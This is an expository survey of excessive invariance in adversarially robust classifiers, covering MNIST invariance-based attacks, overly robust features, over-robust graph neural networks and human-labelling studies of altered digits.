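Tramèr and colleagues start with the training data. Suppose the budget $\varepsilon$ is larger than the label-changing distance. A model can still be robust on every training example, but only if any two examples with different labels are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. Otherwise, the image halfway between them would lie within $\varepsilon$ of both, and the model would have to give it both labels.

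In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets. For every training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, using the $\ell_\infty$ distance. The table gives the smallest distances. They left out a few duplicated or very noisy images from SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and from Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine classes.

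| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest gap, training to training | Smallest gap, test to training | Half the training gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.368 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

A classifier could therefore be robust on every MNIST training image at budgets up to about 0.368, and on every CIFAR-10 training image at budgets up to 0.106 (27/255). A budget of 0.4 is slightly too large for MNIST because at least one pair of training images conflicts, but a few such pairs among 60,000 images would hardly affect the average score.

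Yang and colleagues also prove that if all classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier gives the original label after every change smaller than $r$. Their classifier gives each image the label of the nearest class. A change smaller than $r$ leaves the image less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the label stays the same.

They conclude that accuracy and robustness do not conflict on these datasets at the usual budgets. But the theorem guarantees a classifier that keeps the original label even if the true label changes. If somebody redraws a 3 as a 5 without changing any pixel by more than 0.35, this classifier must still label the image a 3, so it is over-robust at budgets that large.

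A member of Tramèr's team altered MNIST digits by hand, changing no pixel by more than 0.4, and people agreed on a new digit for 88% of them. Yet no two training images of different classes are closer than 0.737 in $\ell_\infty$ distance, mainly because MNIST digits are almost pure black and white. Two real digits of different classes nearly always have some pixel that is black in one and white in the other, which alone makes the distance close to 1. People can also read digits drawn in grey, so one digit can be turned into another with much smaller changes, but MNIST has hardly any grey digits.

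The gap between the classes also gives little information about where the true label changes. If one digit fades gradually into another that is 0.737 away, and people switch from one reading to the other along the way, the switch happens within 0.37 of at least one of the two originals. There may also be a stretch in the middle where they see no digit at all. Yang and colleagues accept that some dogs may look like cats, but note that standard datasets are clean and mostly leave such pictures out. Tramèr and colleagues go further, suggesting that even an infinitely large version of MNIST, whose digits are centred and straightened, might not contain their altered digits.

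Separation makes a robust classifier possible, but training may still fail to find one that works on new images. Yang and colleagues trained networks with access to the test images and reached 99.99% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 0.031. Without that access, their best network reached 52%.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a task in which this gap is as wide as possible. Each input has many coordinates equal to 1 or −1 and a tiny last coordinate whose sign is the label, so an accurate classifier is easy to learn. The large coordinates also determine the label, but through an arbitrary rule that assigns a label to each pattern separately. An attacker can set the tiny coordinate to 0, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule.

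For 1,000 training examples, their construction uses 16 large coordinates, which can form 65,536 patterns. The examples cover at most about 1.5% of these patterns, and a learner can only guess the labels of the rest. Averaged over all possible rules, robust accuracy is below 51%, although a classifier with 100% robust accuracy exists for each rule.

MNIST is evidently easier. The classifier certified at 0.4 was trained without the test digits, yet its prediction is provably constant within that distance of most of them. From this, Tramèr and colleagues infer that MNIST contains features that predict the label and remain intact under changes to the image large enough to alter that label.

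### How a cleaned dataset produces overly-robust features

Tramèr and colleagues call these features overly robust. Their example is the number of pixels in an image that are brighter than 1/2. This number is presumably a poor predictor of whether a digit is an 8 across all the ways people might write one, but they report that it is fairly predictive in MNIST. An attacker with a budget of 0.4 cannot push a black or white pixel across 1/2, but may be able to make the 8 look like another digit without changing the count.

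They build a mathematical model of the same situation. A hidden variable $z$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has $d + 2$ features:

$$x_1 = \frac{z}{2}, \qquad x_2 = \begin{cases} z & \text{with probability } \frac{1 + 1/k}{2} \\ -z & \text{with probability } \frac{1 - 1/k}{2} \end{cases}, \qquad x_3, \dots, x_{d+2} \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(\frac{z}{\sqrt{d}},\, k\Big)$$

The last group consists of independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $z/\sqrt{d}$ and variance $k$. The true label is the sign of $x_1$. Since $x_1$ is always 0.5 or −0.5, no $\ell_\infty$ change smaller than 0.5 can alter the true label, but one slightly larger than 0.5 always can.

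The constant $k$ controls how much the other features vary for reasons unrelated to the label. In the real world, $k$ is large, for example 100. People who assemble a dataset remove unusual inputs, which reduces this variation. For the dataset, $k$ is therefore modeled as $1 + \alpha$, with $\alpha$ small. The table shows the effect for $\alpha = 0.1$.

| Feature | Sign matches the true label when $k = 100$ | Sign matches the true label when $k = 1.1$ |
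|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 100% | 100% |
| $x_2$ | 50.5% | 95.5% |
| sum of $x_3$ to $x_{d+2}$ | 54% | 83% |

Cleaning has turned $x_2$ from a feature that predicts the label barely better than chance into a good predictor. The model also includes labelling mistakes, so with a small probability $\delta$ the label in the dataset is the opposite of the true one. Training and test data both come from this cleaned and slightly mislabelled source.

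Now take the classifier that answers with the sign of $x_2$. This feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of up to 0.99 leaves its sign alone. The classifier is therefore exactly as accurate under attack as it is without one. Its rate of agreement with the true label is

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{1 + \alpha}\Big) \ge 1 - \frac{\alpha}{2}$$

which for $\alpha = 0.1$ is 95.5%, just above the bound of 95%. (Tramèr and colleagues give $1 - \alpha/2$ as the accuracy on the dataset's own labels, which overlooks the labelling mistakes. With $\delta$ at 1%, that accuracy is 94.5%.)

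With the same budget, an attacker can make this classifier wrong on every input. If $x_2$ agrees with the true label, the attacker moves $x_1$ past 0, which changes the true label but not the classifier's output. If $x_2$ disagrees, the classifier is already wrong. The next table compares this classifier with the one that uses $x_1$, for $\delta$ = 1%.

| Measure | Uses $x_1$ | Uses $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
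| Accuracy on the dataset | 99% | 94.5% |
| Robust accuracy, budget 0.4 | 99% | 94.5% |
| Robust accuracy, budget 0.99 | 0% | 94.5% |
| Agreement with the true label under attack, budget 0.99 | 100% | 0% |
| Agreement with the true label when $k = 100$ | 100% | 50.5% |

Adversarial training with a budget of 0.99 would favour $x_2$ and reduce ordinary accuracy by less than five percentage points. The test data would not reveal the problem, because they were cleaned in the same way as the training data. It could be found by computing the true labels of altered inputs or by testing on fresh data from outside the cleaned collection.

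Tramèr and colleagues use the same model to explain excessive sensitivity. They state that the most accurate classifier on the dataset agrees with the true label with probability at least $1 - \delta$, but that $\ell_\infty$ changes of a size proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$ can reduce this agreement to 0%. In their proof, this classifier is a weighted sum of all the features, with weights proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$ on the last $d$ of them. If an attacker shifts each of those $d$ features by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$, the small effects add up to a change in the score that does not shrink as $d$ grows. When $d is large enough, each shift is far below 0.5 and does not change the true label.

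This part of the argument has a gap. Since $x_1$ determines $z$ exactly, the other features add no information, and the sign of $x_1$ is the best possible prediction. A classifier that uses only this sign withstands every change below 0.5. The labelling mistakes do not change this, because they are random and no feature predicts them. In a footnote, Tramèr and colleagues mention an alternative that does work, which is to define $x_1$ so that some types of classifier have difficulty learning it.

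Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$, $d = 10{,}000$, and a classifier cannot use $x_1$. The best weighting of the remaining features gives a typical input a score of about 4.9, of which 3.0 comes from $x_2$ and 1.8 from all the others. An attacker who shifts each of the 10,000 weak features by 0.03 lowers the score by more than 5, which reverses the classifier's prediction. But this classifier agrees with the true label only about 96% of the time, so the guarantee of $1 - \delta$ no longer holds. The result about $x_2$ does not depend on this example.

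The model proves that careful data collection alone can produce an overly-robust feature. It also suggests a remedy: randomising the irrelevant features during training. Tramèr and colleagues had partial success with a version of this on MNIST. The model cannot establish how much real classifiers rely on such features, because $x_2$ was included by design.

### Graphs in which each link counts as evidence

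Gosch and colleagues also simulate their data, but they test standard networks that nobody had trained to resist attacks. These are graph neural networks, which classify a node from its own features and those of the nodes linked to it. The graphs come from a contextual stochastic block model, a recipe with three steps:

1. Give each node one of two classes at random.
2. Draw 21 numerical features for the node from a normal distribution centred on a point that depends on its class. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is $K$.
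3. Link each pair of nodes with probability 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they do not.

With 1,000 nodes, this gives the average node about three links to its own class and fewer than one to the other. Gosch and colleagues chose these values to match CORA, a graph of scientific papers linked by citations. For each $K$, they generated ten graphs, trained the networks on them and then added 1,000 test nodes to each graph, one at a time.

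The true label, before and after an attack, is the node's more probable class, calculated from its features, its links and the classes of the other nodes.

A node's true class can be calculated by hand from its score, which is the logarithm of the odds that it belongs to class A rather than class B. Each link to an A node adds about 1.44 to the score, the logarithm of the ratio of the two link probabilities (0.63/0.15), and each link to a B node subtracts the same amount. The features of a typical A node add $K^2/2$. If such a node has three links to A nodes and one to a B node, and $K = 1$, its score is $2 \times 1.44 + 0.5$, or about 3.4, so its true class is A. One new link to a B node lowers the score to 1.9, a second to 0.5 and a third to −0.9, which makes the true class B.

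Cutting a link to an A node has the same effect as adding a link to a B node. Gosch and colleagues prove that these are the most efficient changes and that it makes no difference which nodes of the right class the attacker picks. When the features are more informative, the attacker needs more changes. With $K = 3$ the same node starts at 7.4, and the attacker needs six new links to turn it into a B.

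The next table gives the share of test nodes whose true class changes when an attacker adds links to nodes of the other class. A node's degree is the number of links it has.

| | $K = 0.5$ | $K = 1$ | $K = 2$ | $K = 3$ | $K = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible accuracy, features only | 59.0% | 68.4% | 83.4% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| Best possible accuracy, features and links | 90.3% | 91.7% | 94.7% | 97.4% | 99.8% |
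| True class changes after 1 new link | 11.2% | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| True class changes after 3 new links | 53.8% | 46.8% | 28.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| True class changes after degree + 2 new links | 100% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

At $K = 1$, three changes alter the true class of 46.8% of nodes, and with a budget of the node's degree plus two, the share rises to 99.4%. The second figure is so high because, if all of a node's links lead to A, an equal number of links to B cancels them, and two more lower the score by 2.9. Only about 1% of A nodes have features that favour A strongly enough to offset that drop.

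Gosch and colleagues took budgets of this size from earlier work on graph attacks, which limited the number of changed links to try to keep the node's class the same. In these simulations, a network whose predictions never change within the larger budget must be wrong on some altered graph for almost every node it originally classified correctly.

Some researchers have tried to keep attacks unnoticeable by preserving overall properties of the graph, such as how many nodes have each degree, but such attacks can still change a node's true class. Suppose one link joins two nodes of class A and another joins two nodes of class B. An attacker can swap the ends so that each link joins an A to a B. Every node has as many links as before, but both links now count as evidence for the wrong class. In a second simulation, with a few nodes of very high degree, Gosch and colleagues found that a test for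 preserved degrees made almost no difference to over-robustness.

### Measuring robustness that persists too long

To find over-robust predictions, Gosch and colleagues use the $\ell_2$-weak attack, which links the target node to the nodes of the other class whose features are most similar to its own. These links are as strong evidence about the true class as any others. But a graph neural network combines the features of neighbouring nodes, and neighbours that resemble the target hardly change the result. The attack therefore changes the true class as fast as possible while having little effect on the network's prediction.

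They define a model's robustness at a node as the number of changes it withstands within the budget, divided by the node's degree. Averaging over the test nodes gives the conventional measure $R(f)$. A second average, $R(f, g)$, counts changes only as long as the true class, computed by the best possible classifier $g$, stays the same. The share of measured robustness that lies beyond this point is

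$$R^{\text{over}} = 1 - \frac{R(f, g)}{R(f)}$$

The true label of the node with four links from the example above changes from A to B at the third change. Suppose the budget is four changes and the model predicts A throughout. Its conventional robustness at this node is 4/4, but A is correct only for the first two changes, so the corrected figure is 2/4. If this were the only test node, $R^{\text{over}}$ would be 50%.

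Gosch and colleagues tested six kinds of graph neural network, and all of them were over-robust when the links mattered for classification. One was the graph convolutional network (GCN), which repeatedly averages each node's features with those of its neighbours. At $K = 0.5$, with a budget equal to the node's degree, 30.3% of the GCN's measured robustness was over-robustness. For a network that ignores the links, and so never changes its answer when they change, the share was 35.6%, the highest value possible against this attack.

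The result depends heavily on the attack. The table gives $R^{\text{over}}$ at $K = 0.5$ for the GCN alone and for the GCN combined with label propagation, which is explained below.

| Attack | How it chooses links | GCN | GCN with label propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$-weak | most similar nodes of the other class | 30.3% | 20.9% |
| DICE | random nodes of the other class | 29.2% | 20.0% |
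| SGA | gradients of a simplified stand-in model | 16.9% | 6.2% |
| Nettack | links that most mislead a simplified stand-in model | 11.4% | 3.6% |
| GR-BCD | gradients of the attacked model itself | 7.6% | 1.9% |

A stronger attack changes the model's answer sooner, often before the true class has changed, so less of the measured robustness lies beyond the change in true class. Since the network is the same in every row, the 7.6% under GR-BCD means that a strong sensitivity-based attack rarely finds the GCN's over-robust predictions, not that the GCN has few of them. An attacker who wants the network to miss a real change of class would use something like $\ell_2$-weak, so 30.3% is the more relevant figure for that threat.

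Gosch and colleagues found that under the strong attacks, the ranking of models by conventional robustness stayed much the same after they corrected for changes in the true class. Weak attacks can give a misleading ranking. Under DICE, for example, label propagation used on its own always looked like the least robust method by a wide margin, but after the correction it was the most robust at $K = 0.5$ and below.

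### Label propagation as a remedy

Label propagation classifies nodes by spreading known labels along the links. Each training node starts with its known label. The method then repeatedly replaces each node's class scores with a mixture of its neighbours' scores and its own starting scores. In the combined version, the GCN's predictions are the starting scores for nodes without a known label.

When the GCN classifies a new node, it uses the neighbours' features but not their known labels, so a B neighbour that resembles an A counts as evidence for A. Label propagation uses the known labels and counts that neighbour as a B. The best possible classifier also uses the labels this way, which explains why combining the GCN with label propagation comes closer to it.

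The remedy reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all, in these simulations. At $K = 0.5$, the GCN alone classifies 71.5% of test nodes correctly and the combination 86.1%, compared with 90.3% for the best possible classifier. Much of the GCN's over-robustness therefore occurs alongside a failure to learn from the links. When the features are highly informative, the combination is slightly less accurate than the GCN alone (94.7% against 96.0% at $K = 5$), but over-robustness is already below 1% in that case. The combination also often improved resistance to sensitivity-based attacks when the links mattered.

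Gosch and colleagues trained their networks in the ordinary way and the networks still became over-robust, so excessive invariance can arise without any effort to make a model robust. In Tramèr and colleagues' model, by contrast, over-robustness arises because adversarial training with too large a budget rewards the wrong feature. Excessive invariance can also coexist with excessive sensitivity, since the same GCN has many sensitivity-based adversarial examples.

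### Evidence from real citation networks

A simulation can settle whether an altered input has really changed class, but the percentages depend on how the data is generated. For example, over-robustness almost disappears at $K = 5$, and the value of $K$ is unknown for real graphs.

In the simulation, adding three links to a node can change its true class by making class B more probable. But adding three citations to a genetics paper does not make it a physics paper. The new citations are misleading evidence about the paper's subject, and a classifier would be right to ignore them. The simulated result carries over best to cases where the links are part of what defines the class, or where the classifier has little other evidence.

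For real data, Gosch and colleagues could only look for indirect signs. In the simulated graphs with $K$ up to 3, altering a node's true class takes on average no more changes than the node's degree. They tested a GCN on Cora-ML, a citation network of 2,810 papers in seven subject areas, by linking each test paper to similar papers from one other area until the prediction changed. Most predictions withstood several times as many new links as the paper originally had. For papers that originally had a single link, the median was more than ten new links.

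Gosch and colleagues conjecture that the most robust quarter of these predictions are over-robust. They may be right, but each paper in Cora-ML has 2,879 features besides its links. If these features identify the paper's subject well, as the features in the simulation do at high $K$, the best possible classifier would also withstand many misleading links. Without a reference classifier for Cora-ML, nobody can tell how much of the GCN's robustness is excessive.

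Label propagation again made the predictions less robust, but accuracy on Cora-ML barely fell, from 87.1% for the GCN alone to 86.7%. Results on four other citation networks were similar. This fits the conjecture, but lower robustness is an improvement only if the predictions were too robust before.

Recent work on graphs still uses definitions that leave out the true class. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) presents a faster way to check whether any small change to a graph can alter a network's output. It describes the adversarial robustness problem as deciding whether such an attack exists. As with the certified MNIST classifier, a proof that no such attack exists may cover changes that alter the true class.

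## Digit images judged by people

Researchers have to ask people for the true label of a handwritten digit because no formula gives it. Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits by no more than robust classifiers are built to withstand, and had 40 people read the altered digits. They then checked whether the classifiers agreed with the people.

The researchers chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset with classifiers trained to withstand large perturbations. A photograph classifier that tiny changes can fool cannot yet be over-robust to large ones. The researchers also wanted to challenge the common view that robust classification of MNIST was nearly solved.

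They cite Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, for that view, but Schott and colleagues argue the opposite. Schott and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' network, which resists $\ell_\infty$ changes, against changes measured by other distances. Changing four pixels was typically enough to fool it, compared with nine for an ordinary network.

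### Rounding every pixel to black or white

Excessive invariance is easiest to see in a classifier that Jacobsen and colleagues described in 2019. The classifier rounds each pixel to 0 if it is below 0.5 and to 1 otherwise, then passes the rounded image to a neural network. Most MNIST pixels are already almost black or almost white, so rounding reduces accuracy only slightly.

With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.4, an attacker can raise a black pixel only to 0.4, which rounds back to 0, and lower a white pixel only to 0.6, which rounds back to 1. If the original is purely black and white, the network therefore receives the same image after rounding as it did before the attack.

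Rounding is crude but works surprisingly well by the usual measure. Schott and colleagues found that, at a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network had 0% robust accuracy and one with rounding had 64%. Mądry and colleagues' network had 88%, but the median change needed to fool it was 0.34, the same as for the rounding network. Rounding fails on the grey pixels that MNIST does contain, because an attacker can push them across 0.5.

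People can see a stroke drawn at brightness 0.4 on a black background, but the classifier rounds it to 0, the same value as the background. Someone can therefore add faint strokes to a 1 until people read it as a 4. After rounding, the altered image is identical to the original, so no network that receives the rounded images can tell them apart.

### How the attack redraws a digit

The automated attack tries to find a small change that gives an image another true label, and so to come close to the label-changing distance $\varepsilon^*(x)$. For the $\ell_0$ distance, which counts changed pixels, it works as follows:

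1. Collect the training images that have a different label from the original, leaving out the 20% that are least typical.
2. Make altered copies of each by rotating it up to 20 degrees, shifting it up to 6 pixels (an MNIST image is 28 pixels wide), shearing it up to 20% and resizing it up to 50%. These changes should not turn one digit into another.
3. Pick the copy that differs from the original in the fewest pixels.
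4. Mark every pixel where the two images differ by more than 0.5, and group the marked pixels into clusters.
5. Apply every possible combination of clusters to the original. Three clusters give eight candidates.
6. Use a generative network, trained to produce images of each digit, to estimate how plausible each candidate is as the new digit.

The last step saves people from inspecting all the candidates. In one example from Tramèr and colleagues, the original is an 8 and the nearest match is a 3. Only one of the three clusters of changed pixels is needed to turn the 8 into a 3, while another just adds pixels to the bottom of the 3. Dropping unnecessary clusters halved the number of changed pixels on average. The successful images differ from their originals in a median of 25 pixels out of 784.

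The $\ell_\infty$ version is simpler because it limits the change to each pixel separately, so the attack doesn't have to choose which pixels to change. The attack picks a target digit that resembles the original, such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1. It then finds the closest transformed training image of that digit and moves every pixel towards it by at most 0.3 or 0.4.

This leaves a faded copy of the old digit mixed with a faint copy of the new one. At a budget of 0.3, the parts of the old strokes that should disappear still have a brightness of 0.7, while the new strokes reach only 0.3. At 0.4, the old strokes are at 0.6 and the new ones at 0.4, so it is much harder to see which are brighter. A small increase in the budget can therefore greatly affect which digit people see.

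Neither version of the attack uses the classifiers under test. Tramèr and colleagues chose this design because human labels are expensive, and one set of labelled images can serve for every model. An attack succeeds if people change their answer, regardless of how any classifier responds. Because the images are not tailored to a particular defence, an attacker who tuned them to one classifier could probably fool it more often.

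One team member also altered 50 randomly chosen test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the budget. Tramèr and colleagues published the attack code, the automatically generated images, and the labels people gave those images.

### How people read the altered digits

Each of the 40 people classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered and half drawn at random from the altered sets. Under the stated rule, an alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on the same new digit. Everyone gave the same answer for 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

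| Alteration | Images whose human label changed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| $\ell_0$, automated | 55% |
| $\ell_\infty$ 0.3, automated | 21% |
| $\ell_\infty$ 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| $\ell_\infty$ 0.4, automated | 37% |
| $\ell_\infty$ 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The last row means that for 44 of the 50 digits, the label-changing distance is at most 0.4. The other rows are weaker evidence about where the true label changes, because a failed attempt does not show that a digit's label can't be changed within that budget. At 0.4, the automated attack failed on 63% of digits, while a person with an editor failed on only 12%. Better drawing might also raise the 26% success rate at 0.3.

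The artist belonged to the research team, which matters little because other people judged the results. But the success rate depended on one person's skill and patience, and 50 digits is a small sample.

The reported counts are also inconsistent. For the $\ell_0$ attack, Tramèr and colleagues report that people agreed on a new digit for 55 images, agreed on the old one for 34 and reached no consensus on 18. These counts add up to 107, although there were only 100 images. In their 2019 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues give 48 instead of 55 in the text, which brings the total to 100, but 55% in the table. For the $\ell_\infty$ attack at 0.3, they give 14 in the text and 21% in the table.

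The most likely explanation is that the higher figures count every image for which a new digit was the most common answer, even if fewer than 70% of people gave it. Both papers used this looser rule to select images for testing classifiers. If this explanation is right, about seven of the 55 $\ell_0$ images and seven of the 21 $\ell_\infty$ images are ambiguous. A classifier that keeps the old label on such an image may still agree with many people.

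The 40 participants made 2,000 judgements of altered digits, spread over 300 images made automatically and at least 50 made by hand. Each image therefore received fewer than six judgements on average, so one person's answer could decide whether an alteration counted as successful.

### Classifiers compared with people

Tramèr and colleagues tested six classifiers on the successful automated images. One was an undefended network. Another, called $\ell_0$ Sparse, uses a sparse Fourier transform to withstand changes to a few pixels. Two were trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, one with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 and the other with an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.

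The remaining two came from Schott and colleagues. Their Analysis by Synthesis model (ABS) learns a separate generative model for each digit. To classify an image, it searches for the closest picture each of the ten models can produce, then chooses the digit whose model fits the image best. Binary-ABS does the same after rounding the pixels to black or white.

The table shows each classifier's agreement with people and its conventional robust accuracy, as reported by Tramèr and colleagues. The agreement columns cover only the 55, 21 and 37 images whose human label changed. The robust accuracy columns show accuracy under sensitivity-based attacks, counting the original MNIST label as correct. The $\ell_0$ attacks could change at most 25 pixels.

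| Classifier | Agreement, $\ell_0$ | Agreement, $\ell_\infty$ 0.3 | Agreement, $\ell_\infty$ 0.4 | Robust accuracy, $\ell_0$ | Robust accuracy, $\ell_\infty$ 0.3 | Robust accuracy, $\ell_\infty$ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $\ell_0$ Sparse | 38% | 19% | 27% | 45% | 8% | 0% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% | 63% | 77% | 60% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% | 43% | 8% | 0% |
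| Trained with $\ell_\infty$ 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% | 0% | 92% | 7% |
| Trained with $\ell_2$ 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% | 40% | 1% | 0% |

All six classifiers agreed with people on 99% of unaltered digits. On the altered digits, every defended classifier agreed with people less often than the undefended network did.

Binary-ABS shows the sharpest contrast between robust accuracy and agreement with people. At a budget of 0.4, it has 60% robust accuracy by the usual measure, but it agrees with people on only 3 (8%) of the 37 images that they read as a new digit. The two percentages describe different images, so they don't show a drop in accuracy from 60% to 8%. People did not switch to a new digit on the other 63 automated images, and a classifier could do well on most of those by keeping its answer.

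Some combinations in the table also pair a defence with changes it was not designed to withstand. For example, the $\ell_2$ network was not trained to withstand $\ell_\infty$ changes, and Tramèr and colleagues do not count its results on those images as successful attacks on the defence.

Among the defended classifiers, those that are more robust do not always agree less with people. ABS is slightly more robust to $\ell_0$ changes than the $\ell_2$-trained network (43% versus 40%), yet it agrees with people on about twice as many of the $\ell_0$ images. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, the $\ell_2$-trained network has only 1% robust accuracy and 5% agreement. A classifier can therefore be too sensitive to some changes and too invariant to others at the same budget, like the graph networks in Gosch and colleagues' simulations.

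Even the undefended network matches the human label on only 7 of the 21 images at 0.3, so most of the failures in that column occur without a defence. Ambiguous images may explain some of these failures. Images at 0.3 are also harder for classifiers than those at 0.4 because, when the human label has changed, a smaller change to the image is less likely to alter a classifier's output.

ABS agrees with people on 3 of the 21 images and the undefended network on 7, a gap that could easily be chance with so few images. Binary-ABS agrees on none, so the undefended network does better on all 7 images where the two differ. If they were equally good, a split that one-sided would occur about once in 64 times. The gap between these two is clearer at 0.4, where the undefended network agrees with people on 19 of 37 images and Binary-ABS on 3.

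A more serious difficulty is that the choice of undefended network partly determines whether defended classifiers look worse than undefended ones on the $\ell_0$ images. In the 2019 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues reported that their undefended baseline agreed with people on 54% of the successful $\ell_0$ images and none of the $\ell_\infty$ images. ABS and the $\ell_\infty$-trained network did slightly better on the $\ell_0$ images, at 58% and 56%. A year later the baseline figures were 80% and 33%, while the $\ell_0$ figures for all five defended classifiers had stayed the same, so the baseline now did better than both ABS and the $\ell_\infty$-trained network on those images.

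### Raising the training budget

A fairer comparison keeps the architecture fixed and varies only the budget. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks of the same design as Mądry and colleagues' with $\ell_\infty$ budgets from 0 to 0.4, and tested them on the successful images. Larger training budgets led to less agreement with people. The conventional measure went the other way:

| Training budget | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 |
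|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 90% |

Conventional robustness hardly extends past the training budget. A network trained at 0.3 withstands 92% of attacks at 0.3 but only 7% at 0.4. Excessive invariance, however, extends to larger budgets. The network trained at 0.2 has almost no conventional robustness at 0.3 or above, yet it is more vulnerable than an undefended network to the invariance-based images at those budgets.

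A network can fail under nearly every attack at 0.3 and still be too insensitive to changes of that size, because the two tests choose their images differently. Robust accuracy depends on the worst image an attacker can find for that particular network, so one failure anywhere within the budget is enough. The invariance test uses a single redrawing of each digit, made without reference to the network. Training at 0.2 probably dampens the network's response to faint strokes in general, enough to make it misclassify many redrawn digits but not enough to protect it from a deliberate search.

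Tramèr and colleagues also found that training with budgets below 0.1 already made networks more vulnerable to these images than undefended networks. This does not follow from the proof about fixed budgets. The proof shows that a budget above the label-changing distance forces mistakes, but 0.1 is presumably below that distance for most digits. Adversarial training can therefore make a network too invariant well before the objective forces mistakes. However, the test sets are the same few dozen images as before, so the overall trend is better evidence than the result at any one budget.

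The researchers repeated the sweep for changes to a few pixels ($\ell_0$ changes). Since training directly against $\ell_0$ attacks is awkward, they trained with the $\ell_1$ distance, which adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes. Networks trained with $\ell_1$ budgets of 5, 10 and 15 had 41%, 59% and 65% robust accuracy against 25-pixel attacks. As the budget rose, the networks agreed with people less often on the $\ell_0$ images.

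### A correct proof and a broken defence

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness, so a critic could blame any failure on incomplete training. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier with a proof of robustness. They calculate with ranges of values instead of single values. At a budget of 0.4, a black pixel becomes the range from 0 to 0.4 and a white pixel the range from 0.6 to 1.

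Suppose a unit in the first layer doubles the white pixel and subtracts the black one. Its output must lie between $2 \times 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.8$ and $2 \times 1 - 0 = 2$. The method passes such ranges through every layer until it has a lower bound on how far the score for the image's label exceeds the score for each of the other nine digits. If all nine bounds are positive, then

$$\arg\max_j f(x')_j = y \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le 0.4$$

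where $y$ is the label of the original image $x$ in the dataset. During training, Zhang and colleagues adjust the network to push these bounds up. Ranges alone are very loose at the start, so they combine them with a tighter but slower method of bounding the scores and gradually phase that out. Their largest MNIST networks misclassified only 2% to 3% of unaltered test digits, and the proof covered between 87% and 88% of test digits at 0.4.

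Tramèr and colleagues ran one of these networks on all 100 of their automated images at 0.4, including the failed ones. It gave the original MNIST label for 96% of them, as the certificate would suggest, but its labels matched people's for only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 hand-made images, its labels matched people's for 12%, little better than guessing among ten digits.

The certified network's scores of 63% and 12% mostly reflect how often the redrawing worked. People saw a new digit in 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones, so a program that always repeated the original label could score at most 63% and 12%. The certified network scored exactly that. It failed on nearly all the successfully redrawn digits in both sets, and its score was lower on the hand-made set because that set contained more of them.

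The proof is correct, but it concerns only the network's answer. The security claim also requires $y$ to remain the right answer for every image within the budget, and $y$ is wrong for at least 44 of the 50 hand-altered digits.

Much of the damage can be predicted without running the network. If 87% of test digits have a certificate at 0.4, and an attacker can redraw 88% of digits within that budget, then at least 75% of digits are in both groups. For each of these, the certificate proves that the network gets the redrawn digit wrong. So if the 50 digits are typical, true robust accuracy at 0.4 is at most 25%, and the measured 12% lowers this bound further.

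The same arithmetic gives a smaller overlap at 0.3. Zhang and colleagues certify up to 93% of test digits at that bound, and hand-drawn changes altered the human label of 26%, so at least 19% fall in both groups. At 0.1, they certify almost 98%, but no comparable human data suggest that the certificate covers digits altered into another class.

### Later studies with digits

In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), Rauter, Nocker and colleagues tested one network before and after adversarial training at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3. Its robust accuracy against sensitivity-based attacks rose from 0% to 88.9%, but its agreement with people on 100 hand-made images from Tramèr and colleagues fell from 80.0% to 57.9%.

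The architecture was the same both times, so differences between unrelated networks cannot explain the drop, as they could in the six-classifier table. The result is only a partial replication because it reuses the original images and their human labels. The 80.0% is also not comparable with the undefended network's 33% and 51% in the earlier study. The hand-made set probably includes images that people still read as the original digit, and a network gets those right by keeping its original answer.

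Rauter and colleagues also used the automated attack to make 500 new images for retraining. They concluded that the algorithm mislabeled its images, so they asked ten people to label them and used the most common answer. This fits the original study, in which the automated $\ell_\infty$ attack usually failed to change what people saw.

A study using newly generated images ranked classifiers differently. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until one classifier labelled the image as, say, a 7 and another labelled it as a 3. At least one of the two must be wrong, and people's judgements can show which. Thirty people looked at 720 of these images and 100 ordinary MNIST digits, and rated how likely each image was to contain each of the ten digits.

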